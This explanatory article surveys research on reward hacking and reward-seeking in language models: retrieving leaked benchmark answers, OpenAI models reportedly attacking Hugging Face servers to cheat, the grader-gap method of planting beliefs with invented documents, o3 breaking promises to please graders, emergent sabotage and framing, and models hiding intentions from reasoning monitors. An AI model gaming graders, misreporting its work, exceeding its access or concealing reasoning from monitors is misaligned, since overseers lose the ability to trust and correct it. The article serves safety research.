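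Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. That would explain why different models search in similar ways, but Gui had no access to their training. Some searches counted as serious, such as listing the installed software, can also have an innocent purpose.

Leaked answers can have a large effect on benchmark scores. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a public programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. A high score on a benchmark with leaked answers is therefore weak evidence of programming skill.

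The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. They were apparently trying to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them. Rogero reports that OpenAI models had already exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. OpenAI removed their access and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but continued the training. If exploits had raised the models' rewards during that time, training would have made similar behaviour more likely.

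### Three different failures

In the cases so far, the model has optimised a wrong reward, like the operator who runs the machine fast because the designer forgot to include repair costs in the reward. An agent can also behave badly after training on a correct reward.

In a 2022 experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, but running right and getting the coin earned the same return on every training level, so training did not favour either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the experiment as an example of right behaviour for the wrong reason.

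The same could happen to the machine's operator. On the usual machine, running carefully is optimal at γ = 0.9, so training there can't distinguish an operator who wants to avoid repairs from one who always chooses the careful setting. On the sturdy machine that never breaks, the first would switch to running fast and earn 20, while the second would keep running carefully and earn 10. The second operator has a regret of 10, although the reward was correct throughout.

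A model can also learn to aim for whatever its grader (the program, person or other model that scores its work) rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking operator runs the machine carefully if the grader deducts reward for repairs and fast if the grader ignores them, regardless of what the owner wants. If the grader rewards exactly what the owner wants, nobody could tell this operator from one who cares about the owner's wishes.

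Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it expects accurate grading.

A designer can correct a wrong reward, and can reduce goal misgeneralisation by training in more varied situations, such as game levels with the coin in different places. But more variety may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts its grader will earn a high reward in every situation.

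### Does reward become the goal?

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that an agent trained to maximise reward doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal, since a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of it. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only determines how strongly training reinforces an action, and the policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or predict it. When the coin agent ran right and got the coin, the update strengthened whatever had made it run right, which had nothing to do with reward.

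This is a good argument against assuming that every trained agent seeks reward, but it would go too far to claim that none do. Language models learn about reinforcement learning and automatic graders from text before this stage of training. If reasoning about the grader leads a model to better-rewarded answers, the update that reinforces those answers will also reinforce that reasoning.

There is evidence of reward-seeking in language models. Højmark and colleagues describe a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. Stray data next to the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

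*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. The transcripts came from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, so the share in ordinary use may be quite different. The paper also cites Anthropic's findings about its own models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Researchers also weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is the strongest of these results, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

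### The grader gap

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, because the model can act on a belief without mentioning it. In these papers, researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed about their graders and observed whether the models' behaviour changed.

The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested. The documents described what graders reward but never showed a model acting on it, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

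Even then, a change in behaviour would have been ambiguous. If a model learns that graders like a certain programming style and starts to use it, it may have concluded that users like it too. The team therefore set the grader against a rival, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature f and the rival prefers its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

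The measure is the rate of f when the grader prefers f and the rival doesn't, minus the rate of f when the rival prefers f and the grader doesn't.

In the machine example, f is running fast and the rival is the owner. An operator who always follows the grader runs fast in the first case and carefully in the second, so the gap is 100 percentage points. The gap is −100 for an operator who always follows the owner and 0 for one who ignores both.

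The team began with three matters of programming style in which neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew between the early and late versions. This growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

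Højmark and colleagues separately examined several explanations for the growth, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for it. The small gaps between other parties alone don't rule out better absorption, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would have no gap there, however well it learned the documents.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

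| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw the documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore had little effect on its behaviour, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. This improvement depends on the model expecting someone to grade its honesty. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

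### Checking the measurement

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the team used models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on average. The team thinks this model's new preference was too weak to override the original model's leaning towards the grader.

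A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to hack programming tests. The average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the version trained to hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which was consistent with Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to hack less thoroughly. These figures are for one style choice on short tasks, but most of the other tests gave results in the same direction. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so the increase suggests a broader sensitivity to graders.

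The method has several weaknesses. The team had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed. Models often didn't recall the documents in complicated tasks, which are the ones that matter most. Training on millions of words of invented text may also change a model in other ways. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning comes from a single training run, so it supports the claim that this can happen, but not an estimate of how much reward-seeking usually grows.

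### Does hacking lead to other misconduct?

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also become dishonest or harmful in unrelated situations. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow habit emergent misalignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about some exploits, through invented documents or its instructions, and trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's real training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developer's aims.

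Claude's weights and Anthropic's environments are private, so other researchers could not use them to repeat this. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried it with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the instructions described three exploits and forbade them, all four models learned to use them. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

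The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The Olmo models that had learned from documents scored between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent on an overall measure of misalignment. Much of this came from one test, in which the models framed a colleague in 15 to 65 per cent of cases. For two of the four models, the documents had raised the score before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misconduct may come from reading about hacking rather than from being rewarded for it.

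In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied programming environments without the documents, leaving the models to discover the exploits themselves. Both became frequent hackers and also cheated more in unfamiliar environments, but tests for wider misconduct showed almost no change. Fine-tuning the same two models on examples of insecure code did make them misbehave more widely, so they weren't immune.

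Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke misconduct by telling the model during training that hacking was evil and that it must never hack. The hacking dropped for a while and then returned, without any wider effect. They conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks and perhaps a mild inclination to use them. In new environments, the models often tried one exploit and then stopped, which a determined reward-seeker would not do.

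A model can be very sensitive to graders in familiar work and much less so elsewhere, which could explain why this seems to conflict with the large grader gap in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b. That gap was measured on short programming tasks, close to what the model had practised, and Yudelson and Ivanov also found the most reward-seeking in tasks that resembled the training.

Model families also differ in how far hacking spreads to new exploits, even when they are about equally able to find them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment in which models learned 13 types of exploit from examples and then faced 13 new ones. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

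Together, these experiments make it likely that a model that learns some reward hacks will use others, at least in similar tasks. Whether this leads to sabotage or deceit seems to depend on the model and how it first learned about the exploits.

### Remedies during training

The most direct remedy is to close the gaps in a test environment, and Thaman's results show how much this can achieve. But developers can't foresee every gap, so researchers have also looked for ways to train a model safely when some remain.

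*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that instructions not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking that four models learned during training, but didn't prevent it. A policy that breaks the rule still earns more reward, so training favours breaking it. Some models continued to hack while describing it in their written reasoning as a way to prevent hacking.

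Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming any evaluation, and then rewarded it for hacking. Without the constitution, this reward raised the model's hacking rate on one set of programming tasks from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with a constitution also learned to hack, even when part of the reward still depended on following it. They cheated less than the original model on simple writing tasks, which were unlike the training tasks, but automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their programming hacks.

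In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tell a model to misbehave during training, then leave out the instruction when people use it. The idea is that a model that cheats on request is following instructions, so training should be less likely to make it dishonest in general. The method doesn't stop the model from learning to hack during training, and may make it learn this faster.

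MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting greatly reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misconduct. Preventing the hacking and using more varied safety training worked similarly well, although Rogero notes that ordinary training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from complex tasks. In a replication, Golechha and colleagues trained one model under six instructions, and it learned to hack under all of them, fastest when told to. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct on two tests. This is weak evidence against the method because each instruction had only one run, but it suggests that the benefit isn't automatic.

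Developers can also detect hacking and penalise it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties with inoculation prompting in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The best methods matched the performance of a model trained where hacking was impossible. But penalties depend on a reliable detector, and the easiest place to look for hacking is the model's written reasoning. In Thaman's tests, models explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28 per cent.

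Penalising what the monitor finds can make this worse. Rogero cites work by OpenAI researchers in which models trained against such a monitor learned to hide their intentions and continued to hack. Even the usual KL penalty may have a similar effect. When Golechha and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.02, their models still hacked, but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt. This may be because the penalty applies to every token that departs from the reference model, so changing only the final program incurs a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning as well. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause. If the effect is real, a penalty meant to keep a model close to trusted behaviour could also make its hacking harder to notice.
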